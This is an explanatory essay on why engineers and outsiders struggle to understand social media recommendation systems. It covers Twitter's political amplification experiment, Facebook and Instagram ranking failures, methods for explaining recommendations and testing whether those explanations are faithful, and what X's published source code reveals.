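When Twitter introduced its personalized timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on a feed of posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million accounts active each day, with a sample of 4% of the other users. The study covered tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020, and counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

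Their measure, amplification, compares the share of people in each group who saw at least one of a party's tweets. If a party reaches 100 of every 1,000 people on the chronological feed and 267 of every 1,000 on the personalized one, its amplification is 167%. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The main party of the right gained more than the main party of the left in six of the seven countries, and in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

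However, when the researchers measured each politician separately, they found no link between party and amplification. Both findings can be true because politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose personalization doubles every politician's reach from 100 people to 200. Party X's two politicians used to reach the same 100 people and now reach 400 different people, so the party's reach has quadrupled. Party Y's two politicians already reached 200 different people and now reach 400, so its reach has only doubled. Whether the system favored X therefore depends on whether reach is measured by party or by politician.

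The researchers acknowledged two weaknesses in the experiment. People in the holdout group saw tweets that others had found through the personalized feed and passed on, so the true effects are probably larger than the measured ones. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system kept changing during the experiment, partly in response to the results.

Huszár and colleagues suggested that parties might use Twitter differently, but left the cause open. When Twitter announced the results, it said that it had identified what was happening, but that why it happened was "a significantly more difficult question", because the pattern came from interactions between people and the platform. The company had the code, the logs, the models and a randomized experiment that had run for four years, so secrecy cannot explain why it didn't know the cause.

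Others have tried to explain the amplification. *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021), from CSMaP, a research center at New York University, pointed out that conservative politicians are "ratioed" more often, meaning that their tweets draw more replies, usually from critics, than likes. A model that counts replies in a tweet's favor would then spread these tweets because people disliked them.

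Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, tested several explanations on later data. They used the feeds of 806 Americans in February 2023, four months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and compared each person's personalized feed with the chronological feed they would have had at the same time. Right-leaning accounts again gained reach on the personalized feed. But they also posted more tweets that stirred up conflict, and Musk replied to them or reposted them more often. After the researchers controlled for such differences, right-leaning accounts no longer gained reach, although left-leaning accounts still lost some. Musk's own account gained the most. In a politically balanced sample of 376 people, it reached 94 on the chronological feed and 179 on the personalized one.

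This makes it less likely that the algorithm directly favored right-wing politics, at least in 2023. The analysis is correlational, so it doesn't settle the cause. Musk may have replied to accounts that were already rising. His attention also can't explain the figures from 2020, because he didn't own Twitter until October 2022.

### Models that depend on one another

Twitter's question was hard partly because a feed comes from many models, and the later ones act on the output of the earlier ones. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes how such systems become hard to maintain. Technical debt is the future work that engineers create for themselves when they take shortcuts. In machine learning, much of it comes from what the paper calls entanglement, meaning that when one input changes, the model's use of all the others may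 change too. Other teams may also be using a model's output without telling the people who run it.

An improvement to one part can therefore damage the whole. Suppose a spam model scores posts from 0 to 1, and the ranking model has learned that people ignore posts scoring above 0.7. The spam team releases a new version that separates spam from ordinary posts more accurately and does better on all the team's tests, but it gives lower scores, so typical spam now gets 0.6. The ranking team has changed nothing, so its model still treats 0.6 as harmless, and spam rises in the feed until the ranking model has trained on enough new data.

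Some models also never stop training. ByteDance built Monolith this way because people's interests can change from one minute to the next, and predictions get worse when the model lags behind. The system pairs each recorded action with the inputs the model had at the time to make a new training example. About once a minute, it sends the live model fresh embeddings for recently active users and items. The parameters of the network itself change more slowly, so it sends those once a day, when traffic is lowest. At noon, the live model therefore combines embeddings from the last minute with a network from the night before. Liu and colleagues report that this mismatch caused no noticeable loss of quality.

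ByteDance uses Monolith in BytePlus Recommend, a product for other businesses. An engineer there who wanted to know why someone saw a certain video yesterday would be examining a model that had been updated about 1,440 times since then. The system saves a full copy of its training parameters only once a day, so loading the latest copy would not reproduce the prediction exactly.

### Learning from its own choices

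All this training uses people's responses to what the system showed them, so a chance result early on can cause a lasting error in the system's estimates. Suppose two posts each have a true 10% chance of a like from any viewer. The system shows each post to 20 people, estimates its chance of a like from their responses, and from then on shows only the post with the higher estimate.

| | Post A | Post B |
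|---|---|---|
| Likes from the first 20 viewers | 3 | 1 |
| Estimated chance of a like | 15% | 5% |
| Further viewers | 1,000 | 0 |
| Further likes | 100 | 0 |
| New estimate | 103 / 1,020 = 10.1% | 5% |

The estimate for A is now almost exactly right. The estimate for B is half what it should be, but no new data corrects it because nobody sees B any more. An offline test on the same records would wrongly show that A is twice as good. Such bad luck is common. About 39% of posts with a true 10% chance of being liked by each viewer get one like or none from their first 20 viewers. Platforms can limit the problem by deliberately showing some posts that the model doesn't favor, as X does when it boosts little-seen posts by small accounts, but they give up some engagement.

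The same process can narrow one person's feed. In 2020, TikTok acknowledged that optimizing for relevance risked producing "an increasingly homogenous stream of videos" (quoted in Skinner, 2022, *How can you oversee an algorithm you can't explain?*).

People who post also learn from the system, and Facebook discovered how much this matters after it changed its News Feed in January 2018 to favor what it called "meaningful social interactions". It wanted to show people more conversation with friends and family and less to watch passively. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal report on leaked company documents, describes a scoring system in which a like counted for 1 point, a reaction such as an angry face for 5, and a substantial comment for 30. Facebook's own researchers later found that publishers and political parties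 were turning to outrage and sensation because these drew comments and reshares. One party in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from about half negative to 80% negative.

The Polish figure is the party's own estimate, with no comparison group, but the mechanism is easy to believe. An A/B test before the launch could have measured how users would respond to existing posts, but not how parties would rewrite their posts once most of their audience had the new feed. Facebook did not know in 2018 how people would adapt, and it could not have learned this from the model, however much access it had.

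### When something breaks

Other surprises come from bugs. Facebook demotes posts from accounts that fact-checkers have repeatedly caught spreading misinformation. In October 2021 its engineers noticed that views of these posts were surging instead, according to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022), which draws on an internal report. Views rose by as much as 30%. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022. During this period the system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

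The report called this a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that it had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to possible risks. Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the incident but said its internal metrics had shown "small, temporary increases" on five occasions. Outsiders had no data to judge which description was more accurate. In both accounts, the engineers eventually traced the problem to a technical fault, which The Verge dates to 2019, more than two years before anyone noticed an effect. Meta called it a software bug, and as far as anyone has disclosed, it was in ordinary code rather than in an unreadable model. The engineers promptly saw on their dashboards that something was wrong, but for five months they did not know the cause.

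Engineers may not know what goes into their models. In 2022 Motherboard published parts of a memo that privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team had written the year before. The engineers compared the company's user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and wrote that they did not have "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how systems use data. As a result, they could not confidently promise a regulator that Facebook would not use a certain kind of data for a certain purpose. Facebook had already suggested acquaintances using phone numbers that people had provided to secure their accounts.

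Facebook denied that the memo showed any breach of the law and said that it left out the company's extensive controls. Its representatives told Motherboard that they did not have technical control over every piece of data, though some of it was marked to show that the user had opted out of its use for advertising. The memo concerns advertising systems, so it's weaker evidence about the feed. But the ignorance it describes comes from missing records, so it would exist even if every model were perfectly readable.

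On 26 February 2025, Instagram users around the world found their Reels, the app's short videos, full of fights, injuries and deaths. The next day Meta said it had fixed "an error" but did not say what it was, according to CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content*. CBS News later found a student in Arizona who ran more than 40 pages of violent videos. On the day of the error he saw posts from months earlier go viral, and he estimated that his pages gained 200,000 followers. He theorized that Instagram had changed its algorithm and that his videos rose because they held people's attention best.

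That is a guess, but it fits the way these systems work. If a filter for violent videos fails, a ranking model trained to predict engagement will promote the ones that hold people's attention. The quick fix suggests that Meta's engineers found at least the immediate fault, so the people who still don't know what went wrong are mostly outside the company. Meta's filters also had gaps on other days. CBS News identified more than 300 accounts that Instagram recommended even though it had flagged their posts as sensitive, and found nearly identical clips side by side, only one of which carried a warning.

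A company can also stay ignorant of how its system works by not studying it. Anneke Buffone studied addictive design and the protection of minors at Meta. In *Wir durften die entscheidenden Fragen nicht stellen* (2026) ("We were not allowed to ask the decisive questions"), an interview with the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, she says critical research became harder after Facebook's documents were leaked in 2021. Buffone is testifying in court against Meta, and the interview gives only her side. But if she is right, Meta's engineers don't know some things about their system because the company chose not to let its researchers investigate them.

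### Is inscrutability an excuse?

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll thinks that people accept the opacity of these systems too easily. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), he argues that every system has a purpose, and that whoever releases it has decided that it serves this purpose well enough. That decision must have had grounds, such as goals, requirements, tests and measures of success, and others can examine these even when nobody can follow the model's calculations. They can also measure the system's inputs, outputs and effects. If a company has no requirements to show, or can't reproduce what its system did last week, in his view it chose to work that way. Kroll calls it "malpractice" when companies use inadequate technology and describe the results as unforeseeable.

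Kroll takes aviation as his model, where systems are very complex and still come with strong guarantees. Aviation engineers start from invariants, properties that must always hold, and design and test around them. Kroll concedes that the mechanisms of learned models are generally hard to understand, and that it is hard to tell why a particular person saw a particular advertisement. But he regards even this as a consequence of how companies choose to design their systems.

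The incidents above make a fair test of the argument.

| Case | What was unknown | Would better engineering have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's ranking failure, 2021–22 | Which fault was undoing the demotions | Probably |
| Facebook's data memo, 2021 | Where user data went | Largely, at high cost |
| Instagram's violent Reels, 2025 | The cause, to outsiders | Probably, but Meta has not published the cause |
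| Facebook's 2018 change | How publishers and parties would adapt | In part |
| Twitter's political amplification, 2020 | Why the right gained more | No |

Kroll's case is strongest for the ranking failure. "Demoting a post must not increase its views" is the sort of invariant an aviation engineer would write down, and Facebook could have checked it continuously on a sample of live posts. A test in 2019 might have missed the bug, since it had no noticeable effect until later, but in October 2021 a permanent check would have directed the engineers to the broken step. Instagram already had such a requirement, since Meta's policy is not to recommend violent content. It seems to have lacked a safeguard that stopped recommendations when the filter failed, though even a good safeguard would let through clips that the classifier doesn't recognize.

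The data memo also describes a record-keeping problem in Kroll's sense. A company can label data when it collects them and keep the labels attached as the data move, and Facebook said it was investing in tools for this. Labels show where a record went, but once a model has trained on the record, its influence is spread across the model's parameters, and deleting the record does not remove that influence.

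Making predictions reproducible takes less storage than it might seem. In an example from Liu and colleagues, Monolith's updates amount to about 400 megabytes a minute. Saving them all would take about 576 gigabytes a day, which is little for a company that runs models of several terabytes. With those updates, the daily copies of the network and a log of each request, an engineer could rerun yesterday's prediction. Kroll is therefore right that being unable to rerun a prediction is a choice, although a rerun would not explain why the system made that prediction.

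Facebook's 2018 change is harder to classify. Kroll says that activists or journalism scholars may foresee effects that programmers miss, and recommends consulting them during design. An editor could well have predicted that rewarding comments would reward anger, but no one could have predicted how far this would go. The people who chose the points had written down their goal clearly, but comments turned out to be a poor measure of it.

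Twitter did almost everything that Kroll asks for. It set up a control group on the first day, kept it for years, measured the outcome and published it, but still couldn't explain why the right gained more. Kroll would probably answer that nobody needs to know the cause, because one can decide what outcome is acceptable and measure whether the system delivers it. That is a good answer for many purposes, but here the verdict depends on which outcome is chosen. Twitter would have broken a rule that required equal amplification for parties, but not a rule about individual politicians. The cause also matters to the judgment. Twitter itself considers amplification a problem if it comes from how the company built the algorithm, but not if it comes from how people use it, and the experiment could not distinguish between the two.

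## Methods for explaining recommendations, and whether the explanations are true

Twitter's experiment measured a whole system's effect on millions of people but did not identify the cause. With explanation methods, an engineer examines one prediction, or one part of the model, and looks for what produced it. Most of these methods return an answer whether or not it is right, so the engineer has to check it against the model's behavior.

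### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of one prediction. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the model's inputs. The engineer hides some inputs, records the prediction v(S) that the model makes from the remaining group S, and repeats this for every possible group. With n inputs in total and |S| inputs in the group, the share of input i is

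share of i = sum over groups S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

This is the average change in the prediction when input i joins, taken over every order in which the inputs could arrive. Two inputs can arrive in only two orders, so the formula shrinks to

share of A = ½ × [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

The earlier model predicts a 4% chance of a reply to a football post on a match day and 1% in every other case. To hide an input, the engineer has to replace it with something else, and the result depends on the replacement. The first column below shows the results when the replacement is "another subject" or "no match". The second shows the results of averaging over typical posts and days, assuming that a tenth of posts are about football and a fifth of days have a match.

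| | Fixed replacement | Average replacement |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 1% | 1.06% |
| v(subject) | 1% | 1.6% |
| v(match day) | 1% | 1.3% |
| v(subject and match day) | 4% | 4% |
| Share of the subject | 1.5 points | 1.62 points |
| Share of the match day | 1.5 points | 1.32 points |

The model is the same in both columns, and the subject looks more important in the second only because football posts are rarer than match days. The even split in the first column is also a convention. A different model, in which each input adds 1.5 points on its own, would get the same shares. Removing one input would lower that model's score by 1.5 points, but it lowers this model's score by all three.

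The number of groups doubles with each new input and passes a billion at 30, so for larger models engineers estimate the shares from a sample of groups. LIME, another attribution method, doesn't use groups. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) describes how LIME varies the inputs around one case, collects the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them, such as a decision tree. The tree is easy to read, but it describes the model's behavior only for similar cases. LIME also requires unrestricted queries to the model, which makes it more suitable for the model's owner than for an outsider.

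### Attention scores

A transformer computes attention scores for every prediction, so an engineer can inspect them without extra computation. (Researchers often call them attention weights, but they are unrelated to ranking weights.) The engineer looks up which past events received the highest scores when the model ranked a candidate, and treats those events as the reason for the ranking.

The scores do reflect real similarities. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on SASRec, a small transformer often used in recommendation research. The test averaged the scores between two sets of 200 films drawn from science fiction, romance, animation and horror, and the pattern showed that the model detected films with shared features.

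However, an attention score measures how much of an event's vector the model mixes in, not how much the event changes the prediction. Suppose one event has a score of 0.9 and a vector that would add 0.1 to the output, while another has a score of 0.1 and a vector that would add 2. The first contributes 0.09 and the second 0.2, so the event with most of the attention contributes less than half as much. In later layers, each entry already contains information from earlier entries, so a high score no longer corresponds to a single event. Wang and colleagues add that attention can only highlight things in the user's history, so it can't reveal or adjust a preference for something the history lacks.

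### Tracing a recommendation to past data

Sometimes the cause of a recommendation lies in the training data, which comes mostly from other people. The influence of a training example is how much the model's prediction would change if engineers trained the model without that example. In the earlier system, which estimated a post's chance of a like from its past viewers, each viewer's influence shrinks as the number of viewers grows. After 3 likes from 20 viewers, deleting one viewer who liked the post would lower the estimate from 15% to 10.5%, an influence of 4.5 percentage points. After 103 likes from 1,020 viewers, the same deletion would lower the estimate by only 0.09 points.

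In a model trained on billions of responses, hardly any single example matters, though thousands of similar ones may matter a great deal together. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so engineers estimate each example's effect from the slope and curvature of the training error. These estimates usually assume that training has brought the error to a minimum, which doesn't fit a system such as ByteDance's Monolith that never stops training. Even a correct result is only a list of other users' responses to posts, and the engineer still has to work out what they have in common.

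Counterfactual explanations, such as "Without this click, that video would not have appeared," use the person's own history and are easier to understand. To find one, the engineer reruns the model with different past actions removed, looking for the smallest removal that takes the video off the list. The earlier matrix-factorization example allows an exact answer. Its user has watched two films, and the system scores film P at 2 and film Q at 1.5. If the user had not watched the first film, P would score 0.5 and Q would still score 1.5, so Q would rank first. Without the second, P would still rank first, by 1.5 to 0, so the first film is the counterfactual cause.

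Long histories make the search harder. One of OneRec's inputs is a list of 256 videos that the user responded to strongly. Testing each video alone takes 256 runs, and testing every pair takes another 32,640. There may also be many correct answers. If someone has watched thirty similar cooking videos and the recommendation disappears once any twelve of them are removed, but no sooner, more than 86 million different sets of twelve would explain it equally well, and the choice of which set to name would be arbitrary.

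A counterfactual of this kind also keeps everything else fixed. If the person had never made the click, the platform would have shown them different posts afterwards, and they would have responded to those instead. The explanation therefore describes what the model computes from the current history, but not how the person's feed came to look as it does.

### Testing an explanation by removing the cause

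An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the output, and merely plausible if it only sounds as though it does. The usual test is to delete or alter the named cause, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Almost any deletion changes a prediction a little, so the engineer should also delete the same number of inputs at random:

faithfulness gap = change after removing the named inputs − change after removing as many random inputs

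Suppose an explanation names five past videos as the reason for a recommendation. Removing them lowers the predicted chance of watching from 30% to 12%, while removing five random videos lowers it to 28%. The first drop is 18 percentage points and the second is 2, and this 16-point gap is good evidence for the explanation. If the random removal had lowered the chance to 13%, the gap would be one point, and the named videos would matter barely more than any others. An engineer can also keep the named inputs and remove the rest, to test whether they are enough on their own. In the football example the subject is not enough, because without a match the prediction stays at 1%.

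The deletion test can miss a real cause. If either of two videos would have been enough to trigger a recommendation, removing one changes nothing. Deletion can also create a history unlike any in the model's training data, such as a "like" with no video attached, and the prediction may then change because the input is strange. The test is still far better than judging an explanation by how convincing it sounds. Counterfactual explanations pass it automatically because they are found by deleting items, but attributions and attention scores may fail it.

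### Sparse autoencoders

Since 2024, researchers have also tried to make the numbers inside recommenders more readable, using a method from research on language models. An autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to reproduce its input. A sparse autoencoder must do so using only a few active numbers at a time. In Wang and colleagues' version, the input is a user's embedding of 64 numbers, which the autoencoder expands to 1,024. It sets all but the 8 largest to zero and rebuilds the original 64 from those:

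z = the k largest values of W₁(x − b), with the rest set to zero

x̂ = W₂z + b

In this formula, x is the embedding, x̂ is the rebuilt copy and k is the number of values kept. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. Researchers call each of the 1,024 positions a feature, although the autoencoder produces these features and they are not inputs to the recommender. Because each user gets only eight features, the autoencoder rebuilds embeddings best when each feature captures a pattern that many users share, such as buying gluten-free food. Ordinary embeddings can be rotated without changing any prediction, but most rotations would spoil the sparsity. The sparsity constraint therefore gives more reason to treat some directions as meaningful than others.

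Training doesn't name the features, so researchers look at the items that activate a feature most strongly, describe what they have in common, and test the description on new items. They can then steer the recommender by changing the feature's value, rebuilding the embedding, and letting the recommender continue from the result. Steering also tests whether the description is faithful. If a feature stands for science fiction, increasing its value should make the recommender suggest more science fiction.

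#### How many features have names

Wang and colleagues applied this to four small recommenders and four public datasets. A language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, named each feature from five cases that activated it strongly, then used the name to predict the feature's activity in ten new cases. A name passed if at least eight of the ten predictions were right. On Amazon grocery reviews and Yelp business reviews, between 63 and 193 of each recommender's 1,024 features had names that passed, compared with between 1 and 10 of the 64 original coordinates.

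With only ten test cases, names that predicted no better than a coin toss would still pass about 5.5% of the time, or for 56 features out of 1,024. The lowest count is barely above what chance would produce, but the higher counts are more convincing. Three experts also rated how well 100 of the high-scoring names fitted the items, giving them an average of 3.89 out of 4. They didn't rate the names that failed, so this shows that the high-scoring names fit well, but not that most features have such a name.

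In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) checked autoencoder features against existing genre labels. They trained transformers with three layers and 64-number embeddings on MovieLens-20M, a set of film ratings, and Music4All, a set of listening histories. For films, the correlation between each genre and its best feature ranged from 0.29 for crime to 0.71 for horror and averaged 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best original coordinates. Some features matched categories that no one had supplied, such as Japanese animation, the *Star Wars* series and films from the 1980s. The features matched broad categories less well. In the music data, one of the original coordinates tracked pop better than any autoencoder feature.

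#### Whether changing a feature works

Wang and colleagues measured how often a feature's named concept appeared among SASRec's top ten recommendations on the Amazon data when that feature was active. Normally it appeared 30.1% of the time. Multiplying the feature by −10 reduced this to 9.3%, and multiplying it by 10 raised it to 43.2%, while the rates for unrelated concepts changed by half a percentage point or less. Changing a feature therefore had the expected effect, but even at ten times the feature's normal strength, its concept was on average missing from the top ten more than half the time.

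Klenitskiy and colleagues adjusted five genre features and found that each genre's share of the recommendations rose steadily as they increased its feature. Related genres sometimes changed too. Increasing the fantasy feature brought more adventure films, and increasing the children's feature reduced crime films and thrillers. Small changes usually reduced the recommender's accuracy by less than 10%, and large ones reduced it much more. An ordinary classifier trained on the genre labels gave about as much control, so the autoencoder's advantage is that it can find patterns nobody has labelled.

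A proper faithfulness test should compare the chosen features with random ones. Neither study did this, but Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) did in *From Insight to Intervention*. To make SASRec depend less on popularity, they created artificial users who had interacted only with the most popular tenth of items or only with the least popular tenth. They measured how differently each feature responded to the two groups, relative to its normal variation, then turned down the features linked to popular items and turned up the others.

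The results use the Gini index, which is 0 when the system recommends every item equally often and rises as recommendations concentrate on fewer items. On film ratings, steering the chosen features gave an index of about 0.66, against 0.74 for the same adjustments to random features. The gap was similar on beer reviews but only about 0.01 on Yelp, where random features did slightly better at the strictest threshold for choosing features. The method clearly found something real in the film and beer data, but the Yelp result is much weaker than the paper's claim of consistent gains across all three datasets suggests.

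A feature can also be easy to interpret without being useful for steering recommendations. *From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) compared two recommenders, ELSA and MultVAE, by matching their features to tags that users had given to films, such as "Quentin Tarantino". MultVAE's features responded more selectively to particular tags, so they looked easier to interpret. But when the researchers boosted the feature that best represented each tag, ELSA's recommendations shifted as intended and MultVAE's did not, because many tags shared the same best-matching feature. Choosing the feature most specific to each tag helped MultVAE somewhat, but ELSA still did better.

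*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) reports the smallest effect, for matrix factorization on Amazon's fashion data. Six of the 50 features had labels related to women's fashion. Raising those six by half increased the share of women's items from 53% to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%. With 50 users and 50 recommendations each, one percentage point is about 25 items out of 2,500. The share kept rising when the researchers turned the features up further, which gives the labels some support. But they didn't adjust six other features for comparison, so a shift this small is weak evidence that the labels are right.

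| Study | Recommender | Features with a usable name | Effect of changing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four models, including SASRec | 63 to 193 of 1,024 (groceries and Yelp) | As named, but often too weak to bring up the concept |
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | Two three-layer transformers | A best match for each of 19 film genres, out of 2,048 | As named, at a cost in accuracy when strong |
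| Ahmadov and Mansoury | SASRec | Looked only for popularity | Better than random features, except in one Yelp setting |
| Spišák and colleagues | ELSA and MultVAE | Many of 8,192, with no exact count | Worked for ELSA, mostly failed for MultVAE |
| Alfasi and colleagues | Matrix factorization | 6 of 50 for women's fashion; 22 had only broad labels | About one percentage point |

#### The distance to a real platform

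All five studies used public datasets and models far smaller than those used in industry. In Wang and colleagues' Amazon test, the table of item embeddings holds about 560,000 numbers (8,713 × 64). Meta's largest HSTU model had 1.5 trillion parameters, nearly three million times as many. Even X's small, publicly released Phoenix model has embeddings four times as wide as SASRec's in that test. The largest dataset in the five studies had about 1.1 million users, while Kuaishou serves about 400 million a day.

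Wang and colleagues argue that their method could extend to industrial systems, because the amount of computing it needs depends on the width of the embedding and not on the size of the recommender. That is a fair point about computing, but naming the features is likely to be harder. The researchers relied on titles, genres and tags to name them, and many short videos have no reliable description. A platform's model also learns from how long people watch and what they skip, so some of its features may represent habits that have no ordinary name.

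### Explanations that platforms give their users

Users can't delete an input and rerun the model, so they mostly have to trust a platform's explanation. TikTok gives reasons for its recommendations, such as "You commented on similar videos". *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) found that TikTok gave this reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never commented on anything.

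The test needed no access to the model. Comments that don't exist can't have caused a recommendation, so at least a third of the recommendations to that account came with a false reason. On an account that does comment, the same notice could be just as wrong without anyone outside TikTok knowing. The figure doesn't show why the notices were wrong. One possibility is that TikTok picks the reason from a short list in a separate step, after the ranking.

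The figure may also be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies that used simulated accounts and found that their results often held only for a short time. The accuracy of explanations also matters for official audits. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) warn that auditors may be checking platforms against explanations that the platforms' own systems produce. Such an audit is circular if the explanations are inaccurate.

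### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a much more specific reason than a stock notice. Given the user's history and the recommended item as text, it returns a sentence such as "You enjoy slow-paced crime dramas, and this one has the same director". Unless the same model also did the ranking, it had no access to the calculation that chose the item. It can write an equally fluent reason for a random item. One simple check is to mix real recommendations with random items and see whether readers can use the explanations to tell them apart. If they can't, the explanations carry no information about the recommender.

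Even when the same language model ranks the films and generates the explanations, engineers still have to test the explanations. If an explanation names a director, for example, they can remove that director's films from the user's history and check whether the model still makes the recommendation.

A fluent description of a feature can still misidentify what the feature represents. In Wang and colleagues' study, a language model described one feature in the Yelp data as fine-dining restaurants with French-inspired cuisine and a focus on wine. The three examples listed are all in Philadelphia, but only one is tagged as French, and another is a beer garden, so the feature may well represent the city instead. An engineer could test this by checking whether it responds to French restaurants elsewhere and to Philadelphia restaurants that aren't French.

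### Why one answer can't expose a lie

The TikTok notice was easy to refute because it contradicted something the researchers knew about the account. A platform that wanted to mislead people would avoid such mistakes. Le Merrer and Trédan compare such a platform to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin color and blames their shoes. The person is wearing those shoes and didn't get in, so the explanation fits everything they know.

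The paper turns this into a proof about systems that give a yes-or-no decision. It divides a person's data x into features the provider may use, x₁, and features it wants to hide, x₂. The dishonest provider proceeds as follows:

1. It makes the real decision y = C(x₁, x₂), using everything.
2. It builds a second model C′ that uses only x₁ and gives the same decision for this person, so that C′(x₁) = y.
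3. It returns y together with a truthful explanation of C′.

A suitable C′ always exists, because it has to match the real model, C, for only one person. The crudest version gives that person the decision y and everyone else the opposite. Le Merrer and Trédan also built a more convincing version with decision trees. With either version, the user receives an explanation that fits their data and the decision and mentions nothing forbidden. Examining that one explanation cannot show whether C or C′ made the decision.

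Comparing several decisions can expose a false explanation. If a club turns one person away, supposedly for their shoes, and admits another in the same shoes, the shoes can't be the whole reason. To catch a provider this way, someone has to find two people who match on everything the provider admits to using but get different decisions. A study using German credit data found that the chance of finding such a pair is low in practice. It suggests that users could pool their observations, or that cryptographic methods might one day let a provider prove which model it used.

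The proof doesn't cover feeds directly, since a feed ranks thousands of posts instead of giving one yes or no. Explanations for feeds are probably harder to check. "Because you follow football accounts" fits almost any football post, and if another user follows the same accounts but didn't see the post, the explanation may still be true, because many other things could have kept the post out of that user's feed. The posts available to rank also change from minute to minute, so nobody can repeat a test under the same conditions. The proof concerns what an outsider can verify, and doesn't show that any platform lies.

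### What engineers can do with these methods

Even an imperfect explanation can help engineers find a bug, because it only has to point to the right place to look. In the earlier example, a new spam model gave lower scores and the ranking model stopped treating spam as unwelcome. Shapley values for the same post before and after the update would show that the spam score no longer lowered the prediction. An engineer could then confirm this by restoring the old score and rerunning the model.

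Steering is useful for adjustments that don't have to be exact. Ahmadov and Mansoury found that turning down the features for popular items hurt accuracy sooner than turning up the features for unpopular ones. An engineer who wants to give unpopular items more exposure would therefore start by turning up the features for those items, then run an A/B test to see how people respond.

None of this can show for certain how the system will behave. For SASRec on the Amazon data, only 157 names passed Wang and colleagues' check, about 15% of the number of features. Even if none of those names mentions dieting, the model could still respond to dieting through a feature without a good name or through information that the autoencoder loses. Replacing SASRec's embeddings with the rebuilt copies lowered its ranking accuracy by 9% on the Amazon data and by 24% on a set of music-listening records, so the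 features leave out part of what the model uses. The names can also go out of date, because a system like Monolith changes its embeddings every minute while the autoencoder still describes the version it was trained on.

Even many tests can't prove that a control always works. Suppose an engineer turns down a feature for violent videos and finds none in 10,000 randomly chosen feeds. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, a platform with 400 million daily users would put violent videos in the feeds of 120,000 people a day.

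## What reading the source code reveals

Attribution, steering and deletion tests all need a running model, which outsiders rarely have. Outsiders sometimes have source code, though, and X has published more of it than any other large platform. Its releases are the best available test of how much someone can learn about a feed by reading its code.

### What X has published since 2023

Twitter released the first version of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Elon Musk predicted that any interested person would be able to determine, "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The release included code for retrieving and ranking posts, but CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* pointed out that it lacked key parameters, trained models and data. Readers could still see that the code multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a blue checkmark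 by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. It also had flags for whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *X's Reply-spam it's limited, you deserve to know why* (2026), a blogger's analysis, press reports said the flags were for testing and monitoring.

X made only two substantive updates to that repository, in July 2023 and September 2025. The second added 65,319 lines at once and connected Grok to ranking and moderation.

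In January 2026, X started a new repository, rewritten mostly in Rust and built around Phoenix. Musk had promised a new version every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The next version took 16 weeks and the one after that took 13. The new code revealed less than the old in some respects. Engadget reported that X had removed the ranking weights "for security reasons" and included nothing about the training data. It also quoted a critic who said that decisions were moving into neural networks that even the company's own engineers could not understand. When a trained model replaces hand-written rules, there is less code to read, and that code determines less of the system's behavior.

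The May 2026 version added the small Phoenix model and a pipeline that anyone can run from retrieval to ranking, according to xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026). The 13 August release made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reproduces part of a TechCrunch report. X added the ranking weights, the visibility filters, code for scoring spam and abuse, SimClusters, and the code it uses to train and run Phoenix. X kept the real training data private, but Antipov notes that it supplied synthetic data for people who want to try the training code.

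Reading works best on explicit rules, and the August release has many. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations, and a comment above it quotes the Brazilian statute. Antipov reports that ranking counts a negative reaction only if the person saw the post in their home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should have less effect. Onyx Digital Intelligence describes a filter for coordinated spam in replies that uses a threshold of 1,000 followers and exempts government accounts and accounts with a high reputation score. People can debate whether governments deserve that exemption because it is written as a rule rather than spread across a model's parameters.

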